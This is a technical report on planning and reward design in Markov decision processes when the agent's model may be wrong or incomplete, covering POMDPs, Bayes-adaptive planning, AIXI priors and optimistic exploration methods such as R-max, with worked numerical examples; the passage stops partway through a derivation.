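# Planning and reward design in Markov decision processes when future states are unknown

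## What can be unknown in a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. The agent may be a robot, a program or a person. Researchers in artificial intelligence, operations research and economics use MDPs to work out how an agent should act, such as which corridor a robot should take through an office building or when a drone should turn back to charge.

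To set up an MDP, a modeller lists every possible state of the world, every action available to the agent, the probability that each action leads to each state, and a reward for each step. Any proof about good behaviour holds only relative to that list. In practice the list is often wrong or incomplete. An agent may have several candidate lists and no way yet to tell which is right, or the world may contain a state that nobody listed. Missing states are also a problem for whoever writes the reward, because they cannot assign a reward to a state they have not thought of.

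### States, actions, reward and value

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define an MDP as a tuple (S, A, T, R). S is a finite set of states and A is a finite set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability of ending in state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

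"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. Whether this holds depends on what the modeller includes in the state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone controller that observes current user demand but not its own battery level. It cannot make good charging decisions, because two situations with the same observed demand can have different futures.

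Numerical rewards, unlike a simple goal, let an agent's designer weigh a small chance of disaster against everything else. The textbook chapter *Planning with Uncertainty* gives the example of an agent whose goal is to minimise its probability of injury in a car accident. That agent would never get into a car, walk down a sidewalk, or even go to the ground floor of a building.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows the policy. Many authors multiply the reward received t steps later by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. This keeps the total finite when the process never ends. If the process is sure to stop, the plain sum of rewards is enough. *Decision Processes*, a section of the same textbook, models the end of such a process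 with a stopping state, where every action leads back to the same state with reward zero.

The best policy satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In words: the value of a state is the highest figure that any action offers, counting its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to. In symbols,

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ],

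where the sum runs over all next states s′. With γ = 1 this is the undiscounted case.

V appears on both sides of the equation, and the usual way to solve it is to start at an imagined end and work backwards. *Decision Processes* does this for a man called Sam, who is either healthy or sick each weekend and either parties or relaxes. He gets 10 for partying and 7 for relaxing when healthy, and 2 and 0 when sick. If he is healthy, he stays healthy with probability 0.7 if he parties and 0.95 if he relaxes. If he is sick, he recovers with probability 0.1 if he parties and 0.5 if he relaxes. With one weekend to go, Sam should party in either state, since nothing comes after. With two to go and γ = 0.8, a sick Sam should relax, because partying is worth 2 + 0.8 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2) = 4.24 and relaxing is worth 0.8 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 4.8. That choice stays the same with more weekends to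 go, and the values settle at 35.71 for healthy and 23.81 for sick.

Sam can do this calculation because he has all the numbers. Kaelbling and colleagues describe planning as starting from a "complete and correct model of the world dynamics and a reward structure". An agent without such a model has to learn from experience or plan with one that is incomplete or partly wrong.

### Two sites and a junction

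A small example, made up for this report, helps distinguish the cases. An agent starts in a state with two actions. "Direct" takes it to site A without penalty, and it cannot come back. "Junction" carries a penalty of 1 and takes it to a fork, where it learns which of the possible MDPs, called environments, it is in and then chooses between site A and site B. The process stops at either site, and there is no discounting.

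There are two possible environments. In environment 1, site A gives a reward of 10 and site B gives 0. In environment 2, these rewards are swapped. The probability of environment 1 is p.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff at site A | 10 | 0 |
| Payoff at site B | 0 | 10 |
| Total for "direct" | 10 | 0 |
| Total for "junction", then the better site | 9 | 9 |

An agent that is certain of environment 1 has p = 1. Working backwards, it values being at the junction at 10, the larger of 10 and 0. At the start, "direct" is therefore worth 0 + 10 = 10 and "junction" is worth −1 + 10 = 9, so the agent chooses "direct". If the agent is instead certain of environment 2, being at the junction is still worth 10, but "direct" is worth 0, so it chooses "junction", which is worth 9.

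The information at the fork is of no use to either agent. The agent in environment 2 gives up 1 unit of payoff because the only road to site B runs through the junction. In environment 1, giving up the same amount would gain the agent nothing. Both agents want the same payoffs and reason in the same way, so they take different first steps only because they have different beliefs about the world.

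### Chance, and a state the agent cannot see

Suppose site A gave a reward of 20 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin, and the agent knew this. The expected reward would be 10, the Bellman equation would need no change, and the agent certain of environment 1 would still go direct. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses the term aleatoric uncertainty for this kind of chance within a known model. It gives the example of a car, where applying the same force twice will not produce quite the same speed. The paper treats such randomness as irreducible, though it concedes that what one could "realistically" find out may be a question for philosophers.

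An MDP allows any amount of chance in what an action does. It allows no doubt at all about where the agent is now. Kaelbling and colleagues lift that restriction with the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds two items to the four above: a set of possible observations, and a function O(s′, a, o) that gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The agent no longer sees the state. It keeps a belief b, a probability for each state, and revises it after every step:

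b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / Pr(o | a, b),

with the sum over all the states s in which the agent might have been. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation and only makes the new beliefs add up to one.

Their example is a corridor of four cells with a goal in the third. The other three cells look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. If a wall at either end blocks the move, the agent stays where it is. The agent starts with a belief that assigns probability one third to each of cells 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its belief becomes 0.1 for cell 1 and 0.45 each for cells 2 and 4. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of cell 4 is 0.736. The belief contains all the information in the agent's history about where it is, so a policy can map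 beliefs to actions without using the history itself.

Partial observability makes planning computationally harder. Badings and colleagues report that a policy that maximizes expected reward in an MDP can be computed in polynomial time, while for POMDPs in general the problem is undecidable. Although the agent in the corridor is unsure which cell it is in, it knows that there are four cells, how they connect and how often its moves fail.

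### Doubt about which environment is the real one

In the running example, when p lies strictly between 0 and 1, the agent has two possible maps and does not know which is true. This is called epistemic uncertainty. Data can reduce it, but not the randomness of chance events. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) explains the difference with a coin of unknown bias. More tosses improve the estimate of the bias, but they do not make the next toss less random.

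*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) builds the same distinction into a theory of causal models, which are closely related to MDPs. In it, one true model holds for all time and the agent does not know which it is, while background conditions are drawn afresh by chance in every period. Longer observation helps the agent learn which model is true, but not what the next draw will be. Likewise, the environment in the running example is either 1 or 2 before the agent moves, and it does not change.

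Formally, one can treat this case as an instance of the previous one. Badings and colleagues describe a multiple-environment MDP, a finite set of MDPs that share their states and actions but differ in their transitions. Adding the environment's number to the state turns such a set into a POMDP. The start state becomes two states, "start in environment 1" and "start in environment 2", which look identical to the agent until it reaches the junction. (The two environments in the example differ in payoffs, not transitions. To fit the definition exactly, one would add an end state that pays 10 and another that pays 0, and let the environment determine which one follows site A.) The agent can then plan over beliefs about environments, as *EUBRL* (2025) does by treating the physical state and the belief as one enlarged state. The case still deserves its own name because the hidden part never changes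 and the model itself is in doubt.

An agent in this position may not have a probability distribution p over the possible models. Badings and colleagues imagine a car whose mass lies somewhere between 950 and 1,050 kg. With no information about which masses are more likely, they see no logical basis for assigning probabilities to them, so the agent has only a set of models. They also point out that most of the usual methods for such sets assume the agent knows which transitions are possible and is unsure only of their probabilities. These methods cannot handle a road that may or may not exist.

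### States missing from the model

Now suppose that a third site, C, lies beyond the junction and that neither environment includes it. No choice of p takes account of C, because the two environments share all the probability. This condition is called unawareness. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) reports a definition from the literature on logic and choice, in which a decision maker is unaware of an event when the states in her subjective state space are not enough to describe it.

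Two calculations fail when an agent encounters something its models don't include. The Bellman equation requires a value V(s′) for every state that may come next. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that value functions exist only on states the agent is aware of, so an agent that reaches any other state has no value to use. Bayes' rule, which updates the agent's beliefs, multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability of the observation under that model, then divides by the sum of these products. If the observation has zero probability under every model in the agent's belief, the rule divides zero by zero and the updated probabilities are undefined.

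*Unintended Consequences* tells the story of a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People began to breed cobras for the money, many of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more than before. The paper suggests that the governor could be described as unaware that anybody might breed snakes, though he later found out. Its other example is an invented tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn so that the sun will rise. The sun always rises, so the tribe never has cause to revise its view. Unawareness can last in the same way in the running example. An agent that is certain of environment 1 goes direct, collects its 10 as predicted, and never comes near the junction or site C.

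The boundary between this case and the others is not always sharp. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) distinguishes methods that refine an existing state space, by splitting a state when its parts turn out to yield different rewards, from methods that can add states or actions the learner had not foreseen. The drone controller without a battery reading could fit either category. Each state on its list combines several that a fuller model would separate, but splitting them requires a variable the controller has never had.

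Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) argue in *MDPs with Unawareness* that a missing state does little harm. If a familiar action leads to a new state, and the agent knows what it can do there, standard learning methods still work. They are more concerned about missing actions, because an agent cannot try an action it has not thought of. They also distinguish an agent that does not suspect it is unaware of anything, and so has no reason to explore, from one that suspects there is more to find.

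Their reassurance about states is sound for a learner that can try things many times. One algorithm they build on counts an action in a state as known only after many attempts. The reassurance is of little use to an agent that chooses once and cannot return, as anyone who goes direct does. Zhu and colleagues call their model of unknown states the first in reinforcement learning. That seems too strong, because the decision maker in the 2010 paper already starts with only part of the state space.

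### The agent and its designer

A designer chooses the reward an agent receives. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) distinguishes two reward functions. The designer uses the true reward, which the paper calls the objective reward, to judge the agent's behaviour. The designed reward, which the paper calls the internal reward, is the function the agent receives and tries to maximise.

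Most research assumes that the agent's reward function is the same as the designer's. Sorg and colleagues grant that this constraint is powerful and simple, and that dropping it complicates the designer's work, but they argue for dropping it because real agents are limited. For instance, an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead may earn more of the designer's reward if it pursues a somewhat different one. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues treat evolution as the designer and ask which reward function would serve best across a range of environments.

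The designer and the agent can be ignorant of different things. The designer may have to write the reward without knowing the environment, while the agent will learn it at the junction. The designer may know about site C but build an agent whose model leaves it out. Or the agent may find site C when the designer never thought of it. In that case the problem is in the reward function R, which assigns a number to each listed state and action. Site C is not listed, so the designer has chosen no number for it, even though under the true reward it may be worth far more than 10, or do serious harm.

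## Averaging over a prior on possible environments

An agent that does not know which environment it is in can still work out a best plan if it has a prior, a probability distribution over the environments it considers possible. In the Bayesian approach, the agent treats its belief about the environment as part of the state and chooses the policy with the highest expected return (total reward).

If the environment really is drawn from the agent's prior, no policy has a higher expected return than the one that maximizes average return over that prior. The agent also needs no separate rule for when to explore. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) explains that this approach turns learning an unknown MDP into a planning problem, for which solution methods already exist.

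### Adding the belief to the state

In the running example, the belief is a single number, p. An agent that does not know its transition probabilities needs more numbers to represent its belief, because each probability could lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The usual model is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits to Duff (2002). The agent keeps a count φ(s, a, s′) for every combination of state, action and next state. Each count starts at a positive number that expresses the prior and goes up by 1 whenever the agent sees that transition.

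The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. Under this distribution, the expected probability of a transition is its share of the relevant counts:

Pr(s′ | s, a, φ) = φ(s, a, s′) / Σ φ(s, a, s″),

where the sum runs over all states s″ that might come next.

Suppose Sam, who spends his weekends partying or relaxing, does not know how likely he is to recover if he relaxes while sick. He starts with a count of 1 for recovering and 1 for staying sick, so his expected probability of recovery is 1/2. If he relaxes and recovers, the counts become 2 and 1, and his expected probability rises to 2/3. If he relaxes and stays sick, it falls to 1/3. If he had been sure from the start that the probability was 1/2, neither outcome would have changed his estimate.

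To plan with these counts, the agent pairs them with the physical state. The survey's name for the pair (s, φ) is a hyper-state. After action a, the agent moves to (s′, φ′) with the probability given above, where φ′ is the same as φ except that the count for the transition just seen is 1 higher. The probabilities of the next pair depend only on the current pair and the action, so the enlarged problem is itself an MDP, and the agent knows all its transition probabilities. The Bellman equation becomes

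V(s, φ) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ Pr(s′ | s, a, φ) · V(s′, φ′) ].

The φ′ on the right-hand side means that the agent values the next state, and chooses its next action, using the belief it will have when it gets there. Information therefore has value in this equation without an exploration bonus. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves that the expected value of an observation is never negative. Intuitively, an agent can always ignore what it has learned and do what it would have done anyway.

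### What the junction is worth

If φ replaces φ′ on the right-hand side, the agent plans as though it will never learn anything. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2012) describes this as planning with the mean MDP, because it amounts to averaging all the possible environments into one and solving that. This common shortcut fails in the running example.

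Let p = 0.6. In the averaged environment, the reward is 0.6 × 10 = 6 at site A and 0.4 × 10 = 4 at site B. "Direct" has a value of 6. "Junction" gives a reward of −1 and then leads to the better of the two averages, so its value is −1 + 6 = 5, and the agent chooses "direct".

An agent that plans over beliefs takes into account that it will know the environment by the time it has to choose a site. It will pick site A with probability 0.6 and site B with probability 0.4, and get 10 either way. "Junction" is therefore worth −1 + 10 = 9, compared with 6 for "direct". The difference of 4 between the two estimates for the junction is the value of the information there. The information has value only because the agent can still choose either site at the fork.

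"Direct" is worth 10p and "junction" is worth 9 whatever p is, so the agent should switch to "direct" when p exceeds 0.9. If the belief is frozen, "junction" is worth −1 plus the larger of 10p and 10(1 − p), and the agent switches when p exceeds 0.45.

| Probability of environment 1 | Direct | Junction, belief frozen | Junction, belief updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
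| 0.9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 9 |

When p is between 0.45 and 0.9, the mean MDP leads the agent to the wrong action, and it loses 9 − 10p on average. When p is below 0.45, the agent takes the right action but underestimates its value. Sorg and colleagues point out that such an agent updates its belief as it gains experience, but not while planning. At p = 0.3, for example, it goes to the junction expecting 6, learns which environment it is in, and gets 9.

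### The cost of planning over beliefs

Few real problems have only two environments and one fork. According to the survey, a full search d steps ahead visits around |S|^d nodes, where |S| is the number of physical states. With ten states and ten steps, that is ten billion nodes. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) notes that the enlarged MDP has infinitely many states, although it can be solved exactly from one starting point over a fixed number of steps. Researchers mostly approximate the solution instead.

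One popular approximation is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a single environment at random from its belief and acts as if it were the true one. In the running example with p = 0.6, the agent draws environment 1 six times in ten, goes direct, and averages 6. The other four times it goes to the junction, learns which environment it is in, and gets 9. Its average is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2, which is better than the mean MDP's 6 but below 9. Other methods keep the full belief and reduce the computation needed for the search. For instance, Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning grows its search tree along simulated paths instead of listing every possible future.

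Sorg and colleagues go back to the mean MDP and add a reward bonus that grows with the agent's uncertainty about the model. Part of this bonus is a constant β times the square root of the summed variances of the next-state probabilities. To apply it to the running example, suppose the fork has a different signpost in each environment, so that the agent is unsure which signpost it will reach. The variance for each signpost is p(1 − p). At p = 0.6 the bonus for "junction" is about 0.69β, and the agent makes the right choice if β is more than about 1.44. (The payoffs are uncertain too, but the bonus for that is the same at both sites and cancels out.)

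A β of about 2.36 would put the switch at 0.9, but finding that number requires solving the full problem, which the bonus was meant to avoid. Sorg and colleagues prove that suitable constants exist for which a version of their agent acts near-optimally, with high probability, on all but a limited number of steps. This guarantee is useful over a long period of learning but offers little to an agent that chooses between the two roads once.

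### Hidden state in environments the agent can see

The Bayesian view also explains a failure in agents that train in some environments and then act in others. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of each habitat, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or it can read a map. It can learn every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reading the map is the best policy in all of them. But it may misread the map in a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek, even though peeking was never the best policy in training.

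The map shows the robot the whole zoo, including exactly where the otters are, but training on a limited set of zoos can't settle the right way to read new maps. Ghosh and colleagues model this ignorance as hidden state in what they call the epistemic POMDP. After training on data D, the agent has a posterior belief Pr(M | D) over MDPs. Each episode starts with one MDP drawn from this belief, which stays fixed until the episode ends. The full state is the pair (M, s), and the agent observes only s. If the prior is right, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return in the new environment.

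For example, suppose an agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses its label until it is right or has guessed 20 times, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. An MDP always has a best policy that needs no memory and no randomness, so a standard algorithm learns to give each picture one label. On a new picture, it either guesses right at once or makes the same wrong guess 20 times. If the agent believes one label has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance, always guessing the first gives an average of 0.4 × 20 = 8 wrong guesses. Trying the other label after a mistake reduces the average to 0.4, but requires memory. The best policy without memory guesses at random, choosing each label with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right, and averages about 0.98 wrong guesses.

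Adding randomness everywhere is not a general solution. Ghosh and colleagues describe a tree of left and right turns whose exit is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. An agent with no memory should choose a side at random at the top and keep turning that way, which gives it a one in two chance of finding the exit on each attempt. With ten levels, an agent that turns at random at every level finds the exit on average once in 1,024 attempts.

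They also construct a case in which the best memoryless policy takes an action that is wrong in every possible environment. One switch gives a reward of 1 or −2 depending on the environment, a second switch has the rewards reversed, and staying put gives 0. If the two environments are equally likely, each switch averages −0.5, so the agent stays put. This result depends on the lack of memory. Over enough steps, an agent that can remember rewards would do better to try a switch and learn which one gives 1.

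Ghosh and colleagues ran their experiments in 2021 on Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically. Their algorithm, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. With 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher on new levels than PPO, a standard learning algorithm, in three games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and matched it in a fourth, BigFish. With only 50 levels of Maze, PPO ended up worse than a random policy, while LEEP did not. Training four policies without the penalty also helped in Maze, but less than LEEP did. They acknowledge that four samples only crudely approximate a full belief. The policies also have no memory, so the experiments do not test the part of the theory about adapting within an episode.

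*Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies Bayes-adaptive learning to language models that reason step by step. Its training objective rewards a model for trying an approach, updating its belief about whether the approach is working, and switching if it is not. The paper includes a proof that an adaptive policy can have an exponentially higher expected return at test time than the best policy that depends only on the current state. The proof does not establish how large the gap usually is.

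*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) builds on the epistemic POMDP for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. It distinguishes this model from meta-learning, where the tasks themselves vary. The epistemic POMDP has only one true MDP, and the distribution represents the agent's uncertainty about it. The paper describes the approach as neutral towards ambiguity, meaning that the agent does not avoid an action just because it knows little about it. Planning with a set of probabilities instead of a single prior can add such caution.

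### Priors with no fixed number of states

Dirichlet counts require a list of possible next states, so a Bayes-adaptive MDP that uses them cannot represent site C unless someone lists it. Nonparametric priors remove this limit by spreading probability over models with any number of states, and the number in use can grow as data come in.

*Scalable nonparametric Bayesian learning for heterogeneous and dynamic velocity fields* (2021) describes one of these, the infinite hidden Markov model, which Beal and colleagues proposed in 2002. From the current state, the process usually repeats a transition it has made before, and the more often it has made that transition, the more likely it is to repeat it. Otherwise it consults a shared second table, called the oracle. The oracle usually picks a state that it has picked before but sometimes creates a new one. If the process has left the current state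 n times and used the oracle m times overall, the probability of a new state is

α / (n + α) × β / (m + β),

where α and β are now constants that set how readily new states appear. With both constants at 1, n = 4 and m = 3, this is 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05. With n = 99 and m = 9 it is 0.001. The probability shrinks as familiar states accumulate, but it never reaches zero.

That model has no actions or rewards. Finale Doshi-Velez's infinite POMDP (2009) extended the idea to an agent that acts. The agent does not need to know how many states there are, and it models in detail only the ones it thinks it has visited. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* uses a related prior that allows an unlimited number of hidden features. Such priors are not yet routine. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) cites a nonparametric prior from 2010 that averages over the number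 of states in a machine, but its own baseline uses a simpler prior that allows at most three states.

These priors solve one of the problems that unlisted states cause. A new state no longer has probability zero, so Bayes' rule no longer divides by zero. But the agent still needs some expectation about what a new state will pay, and before it has seen one, that expectation comes entirely from the prior. It cannot be about site C in particular, only about new states in general. (A placeholder state needs a number of the same kind.)

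### A mixture over every computable environment

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter devised, has a prior over every environment that a computer program could generate, including environments where what happens next depends on the whole history. *AIXIjs* (2017) gives the weight of an environment ν as 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of its shortest description as a program. A 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit description gives a weight of about one in a million. AIXI predicts with the weighted mixture of all these environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under it.

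*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) presents a result that a mixture over deterministic programs is equivalent to a mixture over a much wider set of environments, including ones that involve chance. AIXI therefore does not require the world to be deterministic.

Including the true environment in the prior does not guarantee good behaviour. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that AIXI can perform almost as badly as possible under some priors, even though these priors give every computable environment some weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the best-known case, the "dogmatic prior", under which the agent strongly believes that departing from a certain policy will lead to zero reward forever. As long as that policy yields reasonably high reward, the agent never departs from it and so never learns that the belief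 is false.

Something similar can happen in the running example at p = 0.6 if the agent gives a 1% chance to a trap that raises the junction's penalty from 1 to 1,000. "Junction" is then worth 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × (−990) = −0.99, so the agent takes the direct road, which is worth 6. This is sensible if the 1% is well founded, but if it is a quirk of the prior, the agent will see nothing on the direct road that would correct it.

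### A true world outside every hypothesis

*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) acknowledges that Bayesian agents typically work well only when the true environment is among their hypotheses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a reason to expect that it will not be. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a complete and detailed model of it, let alone many such models. AIXI avoids this difficulty because it is not part of its environment, but it is uncomputable, so its hypotheses exclude any world that contains an agent like it.

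Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads one third of the time or two thirds of the time. Every head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis and every tail halves them. Starting from even odds, the agent favours the second hypothesis by 1,024 to 1 whenever heads are ten ahead. Later, tails will be ten ahead and the agent will be just as sure of the first. Its belief swings between the two false hypotheses forever. *Embedded Agency* lists such oscillation among the possible results of leaving out the truth, along with badly calibrated probabilities and wrong conclusions about causes.

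Adding a third hypothesis, that the coin is fair, fixes the problem. So the basic reply to the objection is that a richer prior leaves less out. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) extends AIXI's class to include environments with access to a "reflective oracle". This device answers questions about programs that themselves use the oracle, and randomises where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. The larger class can contain other agents that reason in the same way. But as *Embedded Agency* points out, agents built on reflective oracles still need unlimited processing power.

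Computable approximations again leave some environments out of the mixture. *AIXIjs* mentions a well-known one, MC-AIXI-CTW, which mixes only models that depend on a fixed number of past steps, so it excludes environments that depend on earlier steps.

A second reply is that the agent can predict well even if the truth is not among its hypotheses. With a Bayesian mixture, the agent's total prediction error exceeds that of any one hypothesis by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior weight. A hypothesis with a prior weight of 1/1,024 can therefore have at most 10 bits less error than the mixture, over any amount of data. If some hypothesis approximates the world well, the agent will soon predict about as well as that hypothesis.

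This reply is convincing for prediction but much less so for action. *Embedded Agency* notes that the known results about how well AIXI acts all assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses. The bound covers only what the agent observes, which depends on the agent's choices. Suppose the true environment is environment 1 with an added site C beyond the junction. Site C has a reward of 30 and appears in none of the agent's hypotheses. An agent with p = 0.95 goes direct and gets 10, but it would have gotten 29 by going through the junction.

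## Giving unlisted states a place in the model

An agent whose hypotheses all leave out site C has no reason to look for it. One remedy is to add a placeholder state to the model that stands for everything the agent does not yet know. This state needs only a reward value and an action that leads to it, not a description of site C. The agent can then plan with it as with any other state.

The methods in this section assign a high reward to new states so that the agent explores them. Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. A Bayesian agent uses its best estimate of a new state's reward, whereas an optimistic agent uses a figure at least as high as any reward it could find.

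### One state for everything untried

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) presents the algorithm E3, short for "Explicit Explore or Exploit". The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. A state becomes known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate the rewards and transition probabilities closely. In any other state, the agent takes the action it has tried least there.

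From a known state, the agent plans with a model made up of the known states and one extra state, s₀, which represents all the others. Every transition out of the known states leads to s₀, and nothing leads out of it. The agent solves this model twice. The first time, s₀ gives no reward, so the solution is the policy that earns the most reward within the known states. The second time, s₀ gives the maximum reward, Rmax, and the known states give none, so the solution is the policy most likely to reach an unknown state. The agent follows the first policy if it earns close to the optimal reward, and otherwise explores using the second.

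Kearns and Singh prove that at least one of these policies always works, either by earning a return within α of the best possible or by having a reasonable chance of reaching an unfamiliar state. Suppose the best policy in the real MDP earns over α more than any policy can earn within the known states. It must then earn at least α on paths that leave them. If no path has a return greater than G, the policy must follow those paths with a probability of at least α/G. The number of states is finite, so exploration must eventually end.

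*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) merged the two calculations into one. Its algorithm starts with a model in which every action in every state leads to a fictitious state that gives a reward of Rmax at every step, forever. The agent follows the best policy for this model. It records an action's reward the first time it tries the action in a given state. After enough tries, it also replaces the transition to the fictitious state with the frequencies it has observed, and plans again. The agent never has to decide whether to explore, because actions look like the best ones available until it has tried them enough times.

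The proof compares the policy's average reward in the model with its average reward in the world. The fictitious state gives at least as much reward as any real state, so the policy's reward in the model is at least the true optimum. Apart from small estimation errors, the two rewards differ only when the agent reaches a state-action pair it does not know, and then by at most Rmax per step. Suppose Rmax is 12 and the policy has a 5% chance of reaching such a pair. Its average reward in the world is then at most 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 below the optimum. If the shortfall is larger, the chance of reaching an unknown pair must be larger too. The agent therefore either gets close to the optimal reward or has a good chance of reaching an unknown pair and learning about it.

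The main term in Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula for how many tries are enough is (4·N·T·Rmax/ε)³. Here N is the number of states, Rmax is the maximum reward, ε is the permitted error, and T is the mixing time, the number of steps a good policy needs to get close to its long-run average. With ten states, a mixing time of ten steps, rewards of up to 1 and an error of 0.1, this comes to 64 billion tries of each action in each state. The formula is polynomial in N, T, Rmax and 1/ε, as the theorem guarantees, but no robot could make that many tries. Brafman and Tennenholtz wrote that they had "little intuition" about how well R-MAX would perform in practice. A usable version has to make do with far fewer tries, and the proof does not cover it.

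*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) adapts R-MAX to rewards that depend on the agent's history, such as one for visiting two rooms in the right order. Its algorithm, QR-Max, tracks the relevant history with a small automaton and learns the environment separately from it. With 100 physical states, 4 actions and 5 automaton states, ordinary R-MAX would have to learn 100 × 4 × 5 = 2,000 combinations. QR-Max learns the 400 physical state-action pairs once and the automaton's behaviour separately. It therefore needs much less experience, but the bound still assumes fixed sets of states and actions.

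### A door at the junction

Suppose the fork in the running example has a door that the agent has never opened. The agent does not know what is behind the door, so it adds a placeholder state there with a value of 12, the highest reward it thinks any site could give.

An agent certain of environment 1 still values the direct road at 10. For this agent, the value of being at the junction has risen from 10 to 12, the largest of 10 (site A), 0 (site B) and 12 (the door). Choosing "junction" is therefore worth −1 + 12 = 11, so the agent prefers it to "direct". The agent makes the same choice for every value of p, since "direct" is worth at most 10 and "junction" is always worth 11. Without the door, the agent chose "direct" whenever p exceeded 0.9.

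At the fork, the agent opens the door. If site C is behind it and gives a reward of 30, the agent's total is 29, which is 19 more than on the direct road. If the site behind the door gives no reward, the total is −1 instead of the certain 10 from the direct road. Optimism is easier to justify if the agent faces the same choice many times. Suppose it returns to the start after each run and learns what is behind the door in one visit. A worthless site then lowers its total by 11 once, or 0.11 per run over 100 runs, while a site with a reward of 30 gains it 19 on every run.

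The result also depends on the placeholder's value of 12. The agent goes to the junction only if the placeholder is worth more than 11, because the detour reduces its reward by 1 and the direct road gives 10. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that the agent knows the maximum reward in advance. They believe it could instead start with a guess and raise it whenever it receives a reward at least as large, though they warn that too low a guess may not encourage enough exploration. In the running example, an agent that guesses 10.5 values "junction" at 9.5, so it takes the direct road and receives 10. Because that reward is below its guess, it never raises the guess and never opens the door.

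A value that is too high causes less trouble for an agent with unlimited time. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) calls its placeholder the "Garden of Eden" state and gives it a higher reward than any real state. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this method almost surely converges to a near-optimal policy in polynomial time if the placeholder's reward is high enough. For an agent that opens the door only once, a higher value only makes it accept a larger sure loss for the chance to look.

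### Actions the agent has not thought of

The door helps only because the agent can see it and knows how to open it. If the agent does not know the door exists, R-MAX has no untried action to connect to the placeholder. Halpern and colleagues deal with this case by adding an "explore" action to every state. Exploring leaves the agent where it is but may make it aware of an action it can take there. In chess, for example, exploring means thinking about the position, which takes time but may bring a good move to mind.

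The discovery probability, D(j, t), is the chance that the agent discovers a new action on its t-th attempt, given that j actions remain to be found and all earlier attempts have failed. By assumption, a larger j never makes discovery harder. The effect of t depends on the problem. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it as the unexplored surface shrinks, while someone looking for a mathematical proof may become less hopeful with every failure. If the agent tests possible actions at random, the probability stays constant.

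Exploring forever does not guarantee success. Consider an agent with one state and two actions, one of which it has yet to discover. It knows that the missing action exists and exactly what it pays, just as a mathematician may know the value of a proof without having one. Suppose D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², so that the chance of success is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second and 1/16 on the third. The chance that the first t attempts all fail is

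(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)).

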